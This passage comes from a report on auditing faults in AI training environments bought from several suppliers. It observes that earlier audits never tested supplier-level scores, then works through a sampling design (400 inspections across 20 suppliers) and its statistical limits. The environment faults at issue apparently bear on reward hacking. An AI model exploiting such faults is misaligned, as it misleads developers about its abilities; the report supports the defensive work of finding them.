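None of these audits computed a supplier score or checked one against inspections. *Avalon-M1* counts faults by repository, *Terminal Wrench* by benchmark, and Rajan by task or rollout. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with injected faults, described earlier, tested single training runs. The case for supplier scores on real training environments therefore rests on statistical theory, simulations and hospital monitoring, where one pooled score doubled the rate of discovery and a later one failed.

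A developer with several suppliers could run the missing test itself by recording every supplier's score, inspecting the same number of randomly chosen environments from each, and checking whether the high-scoring suppliers had more faults. Inspecting 20 environments from each of 20 suppliers would mean 400 inspections, which would take the team in the example 20 weeks. If a typical supplier had faults in 10 percent of its environments, 20 inspections would find two faulty environments on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The test could therefore show whether scores and faults are correlated across suppliers, but it would give only a rough estimate of any one supplier's fault rate.
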